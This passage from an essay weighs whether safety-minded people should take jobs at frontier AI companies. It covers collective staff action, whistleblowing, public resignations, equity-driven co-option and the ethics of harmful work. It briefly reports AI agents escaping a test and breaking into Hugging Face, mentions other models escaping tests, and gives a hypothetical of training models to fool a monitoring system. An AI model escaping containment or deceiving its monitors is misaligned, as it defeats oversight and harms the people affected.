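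The compute estimate matters less than it seems, because the same commenter thinks people can do useful safety work with 0.3% of compute. The commenter also accepts that the group could probably check records of how the company uses its own models. Finding the right ten people is harder. Ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, and a defender of the argument agrees that some members of the group would need unusual drive and political skill.

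The argument mostly doesn't cover non-safety staff. The ten spend their time on safety and choose their own projects. A pretraining engineer already has a full workload and is one of the colleagues the ten have to avoid annoying. Such an engineer could still be a valuable ally by letting the ten monitor a system or explaining how it works. Another commenter suggests that a company using AI to automate its research might give the most important work to a small trusted group. A senior training engineer might be in that group even if the safety team isn't, but a new recruit or a salesperson almost certainly wouldn't be.

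The argument also favours companies that most people worried about AI risk wouldn't choose. Shlegeris says it doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to introduce reasonable safety measures, so one more person would add less. The usual defence of product roles is that they help a careful company stay ahead. That defence applies only to the most careful company, so the two arguments can't justify taking the same job.

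### When staff act together

The clearest case of employees overturning a decision at a frontier AI company was at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board, whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, fired chief executive Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman appeared willing to take them to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, where the nonprofit's mission would no longer bind them. He regained control, and the board was replaced.

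To make that threat work, the staff needed to act together, be hard to replace and have somewhere else to go. Most of them did not need to be senior or work on safety. But their success is a poor sign for anyone hoping to make a company more careful, because they defeated the body that was supposed to hold the company to its mission. Joint pressure works for whatever most of the staff want, so a worried minority can't use it without first persuading many others.

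Employees have sometimes restrained their company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But asking Google to give up one contract is a much smaller request than asking an AI company to slow its main research.

Competition makes joint pressure harder, since each company can say that a rival will do whatever it refuses. Employees can respond by organising across companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports on a 2026 appeal for limits on military AI. The signatories accused US officials of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

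In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* by the day after its publication (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that the signatories thought no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that each would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to an agreement.

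The letter is weak evidence that staff can influence their employers, because management already supported its position. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Senior executives also signed the letter.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this partly to growing concern among staff. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development because its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which is a more immediate cause than staff concern. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had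 released.

AI may also weaken the threat of a walkout, which worked in 2023. That threat gives employees leverage when a company can't operate without them. If agents can do more of the research and write most of the code, the company can keep going for longer with fewer people, and junior engineers lose their bargaining power first.

### Reporting wrongdoing

Even a junior or unpopular employee can report wrongdoing, but they need to have seen something specific. A training engineer might learn that the company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. Someone in sales is much less likely to find out, and the company can also limit what the engineer sees by keeping its teams separate.

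Much of what worries people about frontier AI companies is legal. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and objected instead to the race to build ever stronger systems. A regulator can investigate a false safety report, but a company that openly builds dangerous technology as fast as the law allows may have done nothing an employee could report.

Former OpenAI employees complained in a 2024 open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. California addressed part of this problem in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which bans retaliation against certain employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act also requires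 large developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

As California passed it, though, the Act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes many safety roles, but few product roles and probably only some capabilities roles. Other employees would have to rely on more general laws, such as California's protection for workers who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. The rules differ between countries and states and may have changed since 2025, so an employee should get independent legal advice before sharing any confidential documents.

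### Resigning in public

#### The superalignment team

Even senior safety staff may be able to win little from inside, as the 2024 departures from OpenAI's superalignment team show. The team never got the 20% of OpenAI's compute it was promised, even though one of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. Sutskever and the other leader, Jan Leike, resigned less than a year after the team was formed, according to Fortune (2024).

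A junior engineer who asks for safety resources has no public promise to point to and much less authority than a co-founder. The resignations did not win the compute back. The public criticism that followed got OpenAI to drop its restrictive exit agreements, a real change but one that required much less of the company than providing the compute.

By early 2025, Shlegeris had talked to many people who had left because of safety concerns, and most had not directly criticised their former companies. Many had found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. He usually advises people considering leaving for these reasons to stay if the company has very few safety staff, though this depends on their skills.

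#### Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon

Joe Benton, a safety researcher, was the first of two people to leave Anthropic within about two weeks of each other in late summer 2026, and announced that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thinks even holding progress at its current pace could be a win, but doubts governments will find the will to restrain companies while outsiders can't see what they are building. He hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible.

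Coxon, a British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious than OpenAI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

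*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's resignation post. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives and senior researchers tone this down in the press but express fear in private. He thought US companies could agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

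His criticism of Anthropic was milder in interviews. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED the company was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not currently cutting corners. He feared that competition would eventually force it to do so. Anthropic replied that it had always acknowledged AI's dangers as well as its benefits, and that legally enforceable ways for companies to coordinate could help.

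Two current colleagues publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had been Benton's manager, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Benton, who had already left, also called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

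Hubinger and Marks showed that employees can sometimes warn the public without resigning. But both led safety teams, and their concerns were close to their employer's stated views. A new product engineer who said the same thing might be tolerated less and would certainly get less attention.

#### What followed

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Their proposals included a special committee on AI and a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same legislation. Coxon was also due to testify in October at a New York City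 Council hearing on proposed AI safeguards (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

Most of the people with the power to act quickly did not. Republican leaders in Congress gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and one senior Democrat said anonymously that Coxon was wrong. President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but it has not become law. Sanders had been working on such legislation before the resignation, and the kill switch bill also predates it.

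The companies didn't announce a change of course either. The day after the post, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described them as going "full speed ahead" even as they asked for regulation or a global pause. So Coxon's warning had a large effect on public debate but no clear effect on his former employers' decisions. It may still affect the companies through new laws, or by encouraging other employees to leave. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave a month after the post.

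#### Whether the capabilities work gave the warning weight

Coxon's three years of building models may have made his warning more persuasive, which would be a point in favour of taking a capabilities role. He had seen frontier models from inside two companies and could report what senior colleagues said in private. He was also criticising his own line of work, so it was harder to accuse him of exaggerating the danger to win resources for a safety team.

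The reaction to Coxon's warning suggests that other things mattered more than the job he had held. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described him as a former safety researcher, so some of the audience never learned what his job had been. When WIRED asked Coxon why his warning had spread, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to recent cases of models escaping from tests, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

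In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing him with people who had resigned earlier. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about one million in two days. By September most Americans opposed rapid data centre construction, so many people were ready to listen to criticism of AI companies. Lichtenberg also describes how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. An early burst of attention, perhaps due to luck, can start this process whether or not the claim is true.

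Leike and Sharma both worked on safety, so their smaller audiences fit the idea that a capabilities background helps attract attention. But Coxon also had better timing, had given up shares and had immediate support from colleagues who still worked there. One case isn't enough to separate these causes. People in safety or product roles can also give up shares and choose a good moment.

Someone who takes a capabilities job planning to resign publicly has to believe that the resignation will delay AI by more than their work speeds it up. As a rough estimate, in the earlier illustration with 1,000 equally able researchers, one researcher's three years of work brings AI forward by about ten and a half hours. A warning that delayed AI by one day would more than make up for this. But if only one resignation in 20 received enough attention to have any effect, that one would have to delay AI by nearly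 nine days for the plan to break even on average. The delay would have to be longer for a pretraining researcher, whose work probably speeds up AI more than the average researcher's.

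## How pay and company culture change people's judgement

Someone who plans to transfer, speak up or resign must still want to do so after a few years in the job. Co-option could stop them by changing their judgement or conduct in ways they wouldn't have endorsed beforehand. Even a small yearly risk matters. If one person in ten drops the plan each year, a 20% chance of a transfer after two years falls to about 16%, which is too low to break even in the earlier example where safety work matters for four years.

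### Telling co-option from persuasion

People who join AI companies also change their minds for good reasons. They see unreleased models and failed experiments, and some of what they learn may show that their old fears were exaggerated. Expert 4 in the anonymous survey by 80,000 Hours worries, however, that someone could join OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, make friends with AI researchers, come to admire the systems those researchers build, and end up agreeing that the risk is overblown. This person would never have heard an argument for that view "that they would endorse from their starting point".

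Expert 4's phrase can serve as a test. A person was persuaded if their earlier self would also change their mind when given all the evidence and arguments the person has met since, but not the salary, the shares or the new friends. Otherwise, they were probably co-opted.

For example, two engineers may both have stopped worrying that models will deceive people. One spent a year training models to fool a monitoring system and found that the system nearly always caught them. That result might well have persuaded the engineer's earlier self. The other noticed that brilliant colleagues seem relaxed, but had already known that brilliant people build AI and had worried anyway.

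The test is hard to apply honestly, because people must apply it to their own judgement and may misremember what they used to think. It helps to write down, before starting the job, how likely a catastrophe seems, why, and what evidence would change that view. The note should also cover conduct, because someone can go on believing that AI might kill everyone and still stop applying for safety roles.

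The earlier self could also have been wrong or stubborn, so failing the test is a reason to look at the arguments again but doesn't prove that the new view is false.

### Whether staff worry less than outsiders

Expert 1 says that people at companies that build powerful models tend to "have or develop" the view that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and attributes much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. But a company's staff could end up less worried than outsiders because optimists are more likely to join, because worried people are more likely to leave, or because people change their views on the job, which is the only one of the three that can involve co-option.

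The first two can produce a large gap by themselves. Suppose 200 equally good engineers receive offers and half of them worry about extinction. All the unworried engineers accept, but only half the worried ones do, so a third of the new staff are worried. If 20% of the worried staff and 10% of the others then leave each year, the worried share falls to 28% after two years, compared with 50% of those who received offers, even though nobody changed their mind.

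There is some evidence for each process. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that a company's employees are selected for their belief in its decisions, so most will sincerely give a rosy picture. The resignations of 2024 and 2026 show that some worried people leave. Bengio (2026), a professor, gives one of the most candid accounts of changing one's mind on the job. In an open letter to AI researchers, he writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He describes "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue, until ChatGPT made that too hard. This is one man's account in hindsight, but it suggests that love of the work can bias even someone who has no shares in an AI company.

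It isn't clear that staff at frontier companies worry less. Hubinger and Marks, the Anthropic team leaders who backed Coxon, are much more worried than most of the public. Qureshi describes off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier companies who acknowledged the risks and admitted it was a scary time, but kept building.

Working at an AI company may change how acceptable people find a risk rather than how large they think it is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside an AI company can talk about a 10% chance of doom as if it were ordinary, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. An employee might estimate 10% both on their first day and three years later, but by then find that level of risk normal. A survey of probability estimates alone would miss this change.

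No published survey appears to compare frontier company staff with similar people elsewhere. The nearest ones compare AI researchers in industry generally with academics or the public, and they found small differences or none:

- Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what researchers wrote when asked what worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, only 3% named existential risk, and the share was about the same in industry and academia. The question asked for the biggest worry, so it says little about how worried people were.
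- In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academics who study AI sided with the public. This is a question on which the industry has money at stake, but the gap could come from who joins as easily as from changed minds.

To separate the three explanations, someone would have to survey the same people about their worry over AI risk before they joined, every year in the job, and after they left. If their worry fell during the job and returned after they had left and sold their shares, that would be fairly strong evidence of co-option.

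### Shares that vest over years

The shares in a frontier company's pay package usually *vest*, meaning the employee owns them only after working there for a certain time. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests.

An invented example shows how this affects a decision to leave. An engineer joins Anthropic and is promised 16,000 shares over four years on top of a salary. The first 2,000 vest after six months, and the rest evenly after that. The table uses $97.17 per share, Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading in November 2026.

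| Time of leaving | Value of shares kept | Value of shares given up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $1.55 million |
| 6 months | $194,000 | $1.36 million |
| 2 years | $777,000 | $777,000 |
| 3½ years | $1.36 million | $194,000 |

After the first six months, each extra month of work is worth about $32,000 in shares, so an engineer who decides in March that the job is harmful will find it easy to wait until summer. If the share price doubles, someone who leaves after two years gives up $1.55 million instead of $777,000. Leaving therefore costs the most when the company is doing best, which is likely to be when its models are improving fastest.

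The shares also give the engineer a reason to hope that alarming news doesn't become public. If a public warning cut the share price by 10%, an engineer who had been there two years and sold nothing would lose about $78,000 on vested shares and about the same amount on unvested ones.

#### What Anthropic's public offering changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), its employees held around 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, in this case $2.91 on average. At the first day's closing price, the average option was worth about $94.

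Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined stake of the roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. Individual stakes vary widely. Cameron cites an outside estimate that about 600 early employees have more than $100 million each and up to 2,800 people have more than $10 million.

Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The offering therefore let staff turn some of their paper wealth into cash, but most of it still depended on the share price for the time being.

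This probably makes it easier for long-serving staff to leave, since many could live on what they already own. It does much less for someone taking a fallback job now, who starts with nothing vested and can't get options to buy a $97 share for $2.91. They can also see from the share price each day how much money they would give up by leaving.

The offering also gave employees a small role in governing the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a special class of shares that gives employees votes on a few matters but no money. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If employees' financial stake in the company biases their judgement, this power could weaken a check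 that Anthropic designed to be free of that bias.

### Pressures other than shares

A high salary can make a job hard to leave, even for people without shares. 80,000 Hours says that some people at these companies don't leave as soon as they think they should, and calls this "golden handcuffs". An engineer who takes on a mortgage that only an AI company's pay can cover makes leaving even harder.

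Colleagues also become friends, and quitting over safety can look like an accusation against them. Confidentiality makes this worse because an employee with secret evidence that a model is safe can discuss it only with people who work on the model, so nobody outside can point out a mistake. The employee also has an easy reason to ignore critics, because they haven't seen the evidence.

Promotions can keep someone from moving to safety work even if their beliefs haven't changed. Expert 1 describes the inertia of a comfortable capabilities role, where someone keeps getting promoted and never quite gets round to the most important safety work. Each promotion makes the move harder, because joining a safety team may mean taking a lower rank and starting over.

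This kind of drift is easy to miss because every step is small. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls it "moral seduction" and suggests that it helps explain why the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts. In the paper's example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year, objecting to something slightly worse would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong, so the auditor lets that pass too. By the fourth year, the auditor is helping with a cover-up. An engineer might similarly postpone a transfer until after one launch, then use the same excuse at the next.

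They also point out that people who speak up are certain to lose income and status immediately, while staying quiet only risks trouble later. People facing that choice tend to stay quiet and take the risk. An engineer who leaves an AI company is certain to lose unvested shares, while any harm they do by staying is uncertain and falls mostly on others.

In an interview with TIME that Bengio quotes, Coxon instead described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his former colleagues. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

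This fatalism can affect people who are still frightened of AI, because it doesn't depend on optimism. It is also partly correct, since one engineer can't stop the race. But the person knew that when they took the job, and still planned to move to safety work. If they now give up the plan because the race can't be stopped, they are doing so without having learned anything new, and they fail Expert 4's test.

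### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vesting normally stops affecting people once they leave, because they keep their vested shares. Until May 2024, however, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company risked losing their equity, including vested shares. The agreement also barred signatories from revealing that it existed, according to 80,000 Hours.

Under such terms, the engineer in the example would have risked $777,000 by leaving after two years, in addition to losing the unvested shares. Someone who had worked there longer would usually have had more to lose, and would also have known more that the public might want to hear.

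The secrecy did separate harm because outsiders couldn't tell whether former staff who said nothing bad about OpenAI were content or bound by contract. Current employees couldn't tell either, and might have taken the silence as a sign that their own doubts were unusual. Anyone who judged the company by what its former staff said before May 2024 was relying on a biased sample.

Before accepting a job, a candidate can ask to see the standard exit agreement and ask whether the company can ever cancel vested shares or block their sale. Bad terms are much easier to refuse before the candidate owns anything that depends on them.

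### Experiments on taking sides

None of this shows that a job can bias people who are trying to be accurate. The best evidence of such bias comes from experiments, because the researchers assign the sides, so optimists can't choose their role. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three such experiments.

The first study used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had reason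 to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after it collapsed and the consent form told them the study was about bias.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four: the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents wrote down an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors, which was $14 million.

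The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The experiment doesn't show that money corrupts judgement, although people often cite research like this as evidence that it does. The researchers paid some agents a fixed fee, some according to the sale price, and some through the prospect of a reward from their client. They expected the agents with more at stake to be more biased, but found no significant difference in the private estimates. In the third experiment no agent could gain anything from the sale, yet being on the seller's side was enough to make agents give higher figures, $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

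The experiment was too small, and its payments too low, to show whether $1 million in shares would distort someone's judgement. An agent paid by results earned 50 cents for each extra million dollars, so moving the price by $5 million brought in $2.50, less than the bonus for accuracy. Each combination of role and pay also had only about nine agents.

#### How far the results apply to AI staff

Some differences suggest that the bias would be stronger at an AI company. The participants had been on a side for less than a day, while employees spend years on one. The participants also had an expert figure to aim at, but nobody can set a correct figure for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so there is less to check an estimate against and more room for bias.

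But the participants had no opinion about the fictional company before they started. Someone who takes a fallback job has worried about AI safety for years, and may have friends who share the worry. That could protect their judgement, but the experiments don't test whether it does. The closest comparison is the auditors, who had professional standards to uphold, and the effect on them was modest.

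Studies of medical researchers show a similar pattern in real careers. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* reviews observational studies in which researchers with financial conflicts more often chose comparisons likely to favour a product, or published conclusions that didn't match their results. But companies may also choose to fund researchers who already like their products, so these studies can't show whether the money changed the researchers' judgement. The experiments, in turn, provide little evidence about large sums. Together, the studies and experiments make it likely that a job at an AI company biases some people's judgement of AI risk, but they don't show how many people or by how much.

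### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

80,000 Hours thinks these jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the agents in the experiments were poor judges of their own bias. Scientific American is also sceptical of self-regulation and recommends removing the conflict of interest where possible. For an employee, that would mean selling shares as soon as the rules allow. Selling removes the stake in vested shares but not in unvested ones, which are what make quitting expensive.

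**Savings** make it possible to act on a decision to leave. Someone who spends $80,000 a year and has $160,000 saved outside the company can look for safety work for two years. But there is no good evidence that savings keep a person's judgement sound. Promising to donate company shares may not help either, because the person can tell themselves that staying another year will fund more good work.

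**Friends outside the company** were one of Expert 4's conditions for taking a capabilities role. A good minimum, from 80,000 Hours, is to talk to at least some people whose income doesn't depend on the company's success. No study in this area tests whether such friendships prevent co-option. In the third experiment, agents who never met their clients were biased by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the difference could easily be chance. Still, outside friendships have little downside, and these friends are more likely than colleagues to notice a change in you.

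**Written conditions for quitting** could plausibly counter gradual drift in judgement, because they make the person compare the present with their starting point rather than with last year. The conditions need to be checkable by another person. "If the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague, since an employee whose judgement has drifted can always decide that it hasn't. Better conditions would be "if I haven't applied for a safety role by June 2028" or "if the company releases a model that its own policy says it should hold back". Nobody seems to have tested whether employees who write such conditions follow them.

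**Regular review with an outsider** has the most research support, though it is indirect. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues report that when people must justify themselves to someone whose opinion they know, they tend to drift towards that opinion or look for reasons to defend what they have already done. People think more self-critically when they answer to someone whose expertise and respect they value and whose views they can't easily guess.

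This is a reason to choose the reviewer carefully. A manager will want the employee to stay and a campaigner against AI companies will want them to leave, so the employee can prepare arguments for either one in advance. A better choice would be a respected researcher at a university or nonprofit who has advised some people to take these jobs and others to leave them. The employee could send that person the note they wrote before their first day, their conditions for quitting, and the date of the next review.

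The reviewer can't see confidential work, but much of the evidence of co-option isn't secret. They can ask when the employee last applied for a safety role, how much of their wealth is still in company shares, and what argument changed their mind.

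## Whether harmful work can be justified by later good

Suppose someone honestly estimates that their later safety work will do more good than the job does harm, and checks the estimate with an outsider. They might still hesitate, because most people don't think a good result justifies every way of reaching it. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. The fallback plan also accepts some harm for a larger benefit, so the person has to ask whether it is wrong for the same reason.

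### George and the weapons laboratory

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a job offer much like this one. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. When George objects, the older chemist says that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

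A utilitarian, who judges acts only by the well-being they produce, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams objects that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. George would be responsible for a new weapon he developed, whereas one developed by the rival would be mainly the rival's doing.

An engineer offered a pretraining job is in a similar position to George. Safety jobs are scarce, the company will keep building models, and the next candidate may worry less about the danger. The engineer's case is stronger in some ways. The engineer wants to reduce the same risk that the job adds to, while George would mainly be helping his family. George's laboratory also exists to make weapons, whereas an AI company sells something useful and doesn't want a catastrophe.

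The engineer's case is weaker than George's in another way. George's best reason to accept the job is that he would do the research less eagerly than his rival. The engineer can't plan to do the same, because getting a transfer requires being about as productive as an eager rival would have been.

### MacAskill's defence of controversial careers

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has made the best-known case for taking some harmful jobs. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) begins with the example of Sophie, who could work as a doctor for a charity or earn $150,000 a year elsewhere and donate two-thirds of it. If she would save ten lives a week as a doctor and the next applicant would save nine, her taking the charity job saves only one more life a week. But whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably donate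 very little.

He then extends the argument to "morally controversial" careers, such as engineering for an oil company, but not to "reprehensible" ones, such as being a hit man. His subject is donations. If later safety work takes their place, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the person declines the job, someone else will do it.
2. The person will therefore do no more harm than would have happened anyway. If they do cause extra harm, it will be an unintended side effect of achieving something much better.
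3. The person will later do good that the other candidate would not have done.
4. Taking the job does not betray the person's deepest commitments.
5. So taking the job is ethically better than taking a harmless job that leads to less good.

The claim that someone else will do the job is too simple because it ignores what the displaced candidate does next. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that this candidate takes another job and displaces someone there, which starts a chain of replacements. If about half of the harm would not have happened otherwise, as the earlier labour-market estimate suggests, the applicant can't say that taking the job leaves nobody worse off.

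The defence then depends on the harm being a side effect of something that does much more good. MacAskill compares this with bombing an arms factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. He thinks it would be wrong to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians, so it isn't enough for the good to slightly outweigh the harm.

His main historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler's case shows that working for an evil organisation can be admirable. But Schindler was saving people while he worked and deliberately ran his factories inefficiently, whereas a fallback employee does the job well and hopes to do good later.

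MacAskill grants that George may have good reason to refuse the job, because it would violate his integrity. He thinks many applicants to controversial industries are different, because they either have no deep commitment against the industry or have one based on a mistake. Someone taking a fallback job, though, is committed to reducing AI risk, and would have to argue that this commitment doesn't rule out building AI for a while, just as Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to fund Karl Marx.

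MacAskill also considers people who burn out, fail to get a lucrative job, or pick up their colleagues' values and stop wanting to give. He suggests trying the career for a year or two, announcing the plan publicly, or signing a legal deed to donate. An engineer can do the first two, but no legal commitment can ensure that a safety team will hire them, so the good that a fallback job might lead to is much less certain than a donation.

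### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

MacAskill later helped write a more cautious guide, 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. It advises readers not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even if they expect to do more good overall. One reason is that the job might violate people's rights. Another is that people overestimate the good they will do, especially when they also stand to gain money or status. A harmful job can also damage a person's character and reputation, and there is often a harmless alternative that is nearly as good, which for an engineer might be an ordinary software job.

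The guide allows exceptions. Many philosophers would accept even serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times, depending on how much weight someone puts on consequences. If the harm is only a side effect, a much smaller ratio, perhaps two to five, may be enough.

One way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still work without the harm. The surgeon's plan fails if the patient keeps the organs, but an engineer who trains models would learn just as much if those models turned out to be safe. The harm from a fallback job is therefore normally a side effect.

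These ratios are demanding, as the earlier illustrative figures show. In that example, the job lasts two years, each year of it does a fifth as much harm as a year of the extra safety work does good, and the person leaves if no transfer comes. The table shows how likely a transfer would have to be to meet these ratios.

| Expected good compared with harm | Safety work matters for 10 years | 4 years | 3 years |
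|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Twice as large | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Five times as large | 25% | 100% | Impossible |
| 100 times as large | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Even if a transfer were certain, the person would do only 20 times as much good as harm over ten years. If the job did a tenth as much harm, which may be realistic for some support or product jobs, a 50% chance of a transfer would reach the ratio of 100.

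People around the world haven't agreed to bear extra risk so that an engineer can learn useful skills. The guide's checklist advises against a job whose benefits are less than 100 times its harms if the people it makes worse off don't consent. But its discussion of side effects says that a ratio of two to five may be enough, so it's unclear whether the guide advises against a fallback job that does five times as much good as harm.

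80,000 Hours also discusses working on a factory farm for a year to expose its conditions. It finds this more acceptable if the person's job doesn't directly harm the animals. By the same reasoning, an operations job at an AI company is easier to defend than a pretraining job, as long as it still leads to safety work.

### Why AI jobs are hard to classify

In its 2023 career review, 80,000 Hours said it was "really unclear to us" how capabilities jobs fit this framework. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend them, but said it could easily change its mind.

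The question is hard partly because the harm has no particular victim. Unlike a banker who deceives a borrower by selling a misleading mortgage, a pretraining engineer slightly raises a risk that everyone shares, and nobody may ever be able to connect a death to that engineer's work. People often impose small risks on strangers, for instance by driving to work, and we don't usually think this violates anyone's rights.

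The fallback is also less like the surgeon's plan because everyone shares the risk. The surgeon's victim dies so that other people can live, but if an engineer's career as a whole lowers the risk of extinction, most of the people it endangers also benefit from the protection. MacAskill thinks the people whom climate change will hurt most would agree that Sophie should take the oil job if they knew all the facts. The people endangered by the AI engineer's work might agree to it too, but only if the engineer's estimate of the career's overall effect is right. They can't check that estimate, and the engineer who made it has a financial interest in taking the job.

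80,000 Hours is also uncertain because it thinks that a careful company at the frontier could be crucial to preventing an AI catastrophe, and that in many value systems failing to prevent a catastrophe is about as bad as causing one. This could justify helping such a company, but it also undermines the framework. The rule against a surgeon killing one patient to save five makes sense only if failing to prevent a death isn't as bad as causing one. The argument also depends on the applicant's own work making the company more likely to prevent a catastrophe. An engineer who only makes its models stronger may make that less likely.

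### Small contributions to a large harm

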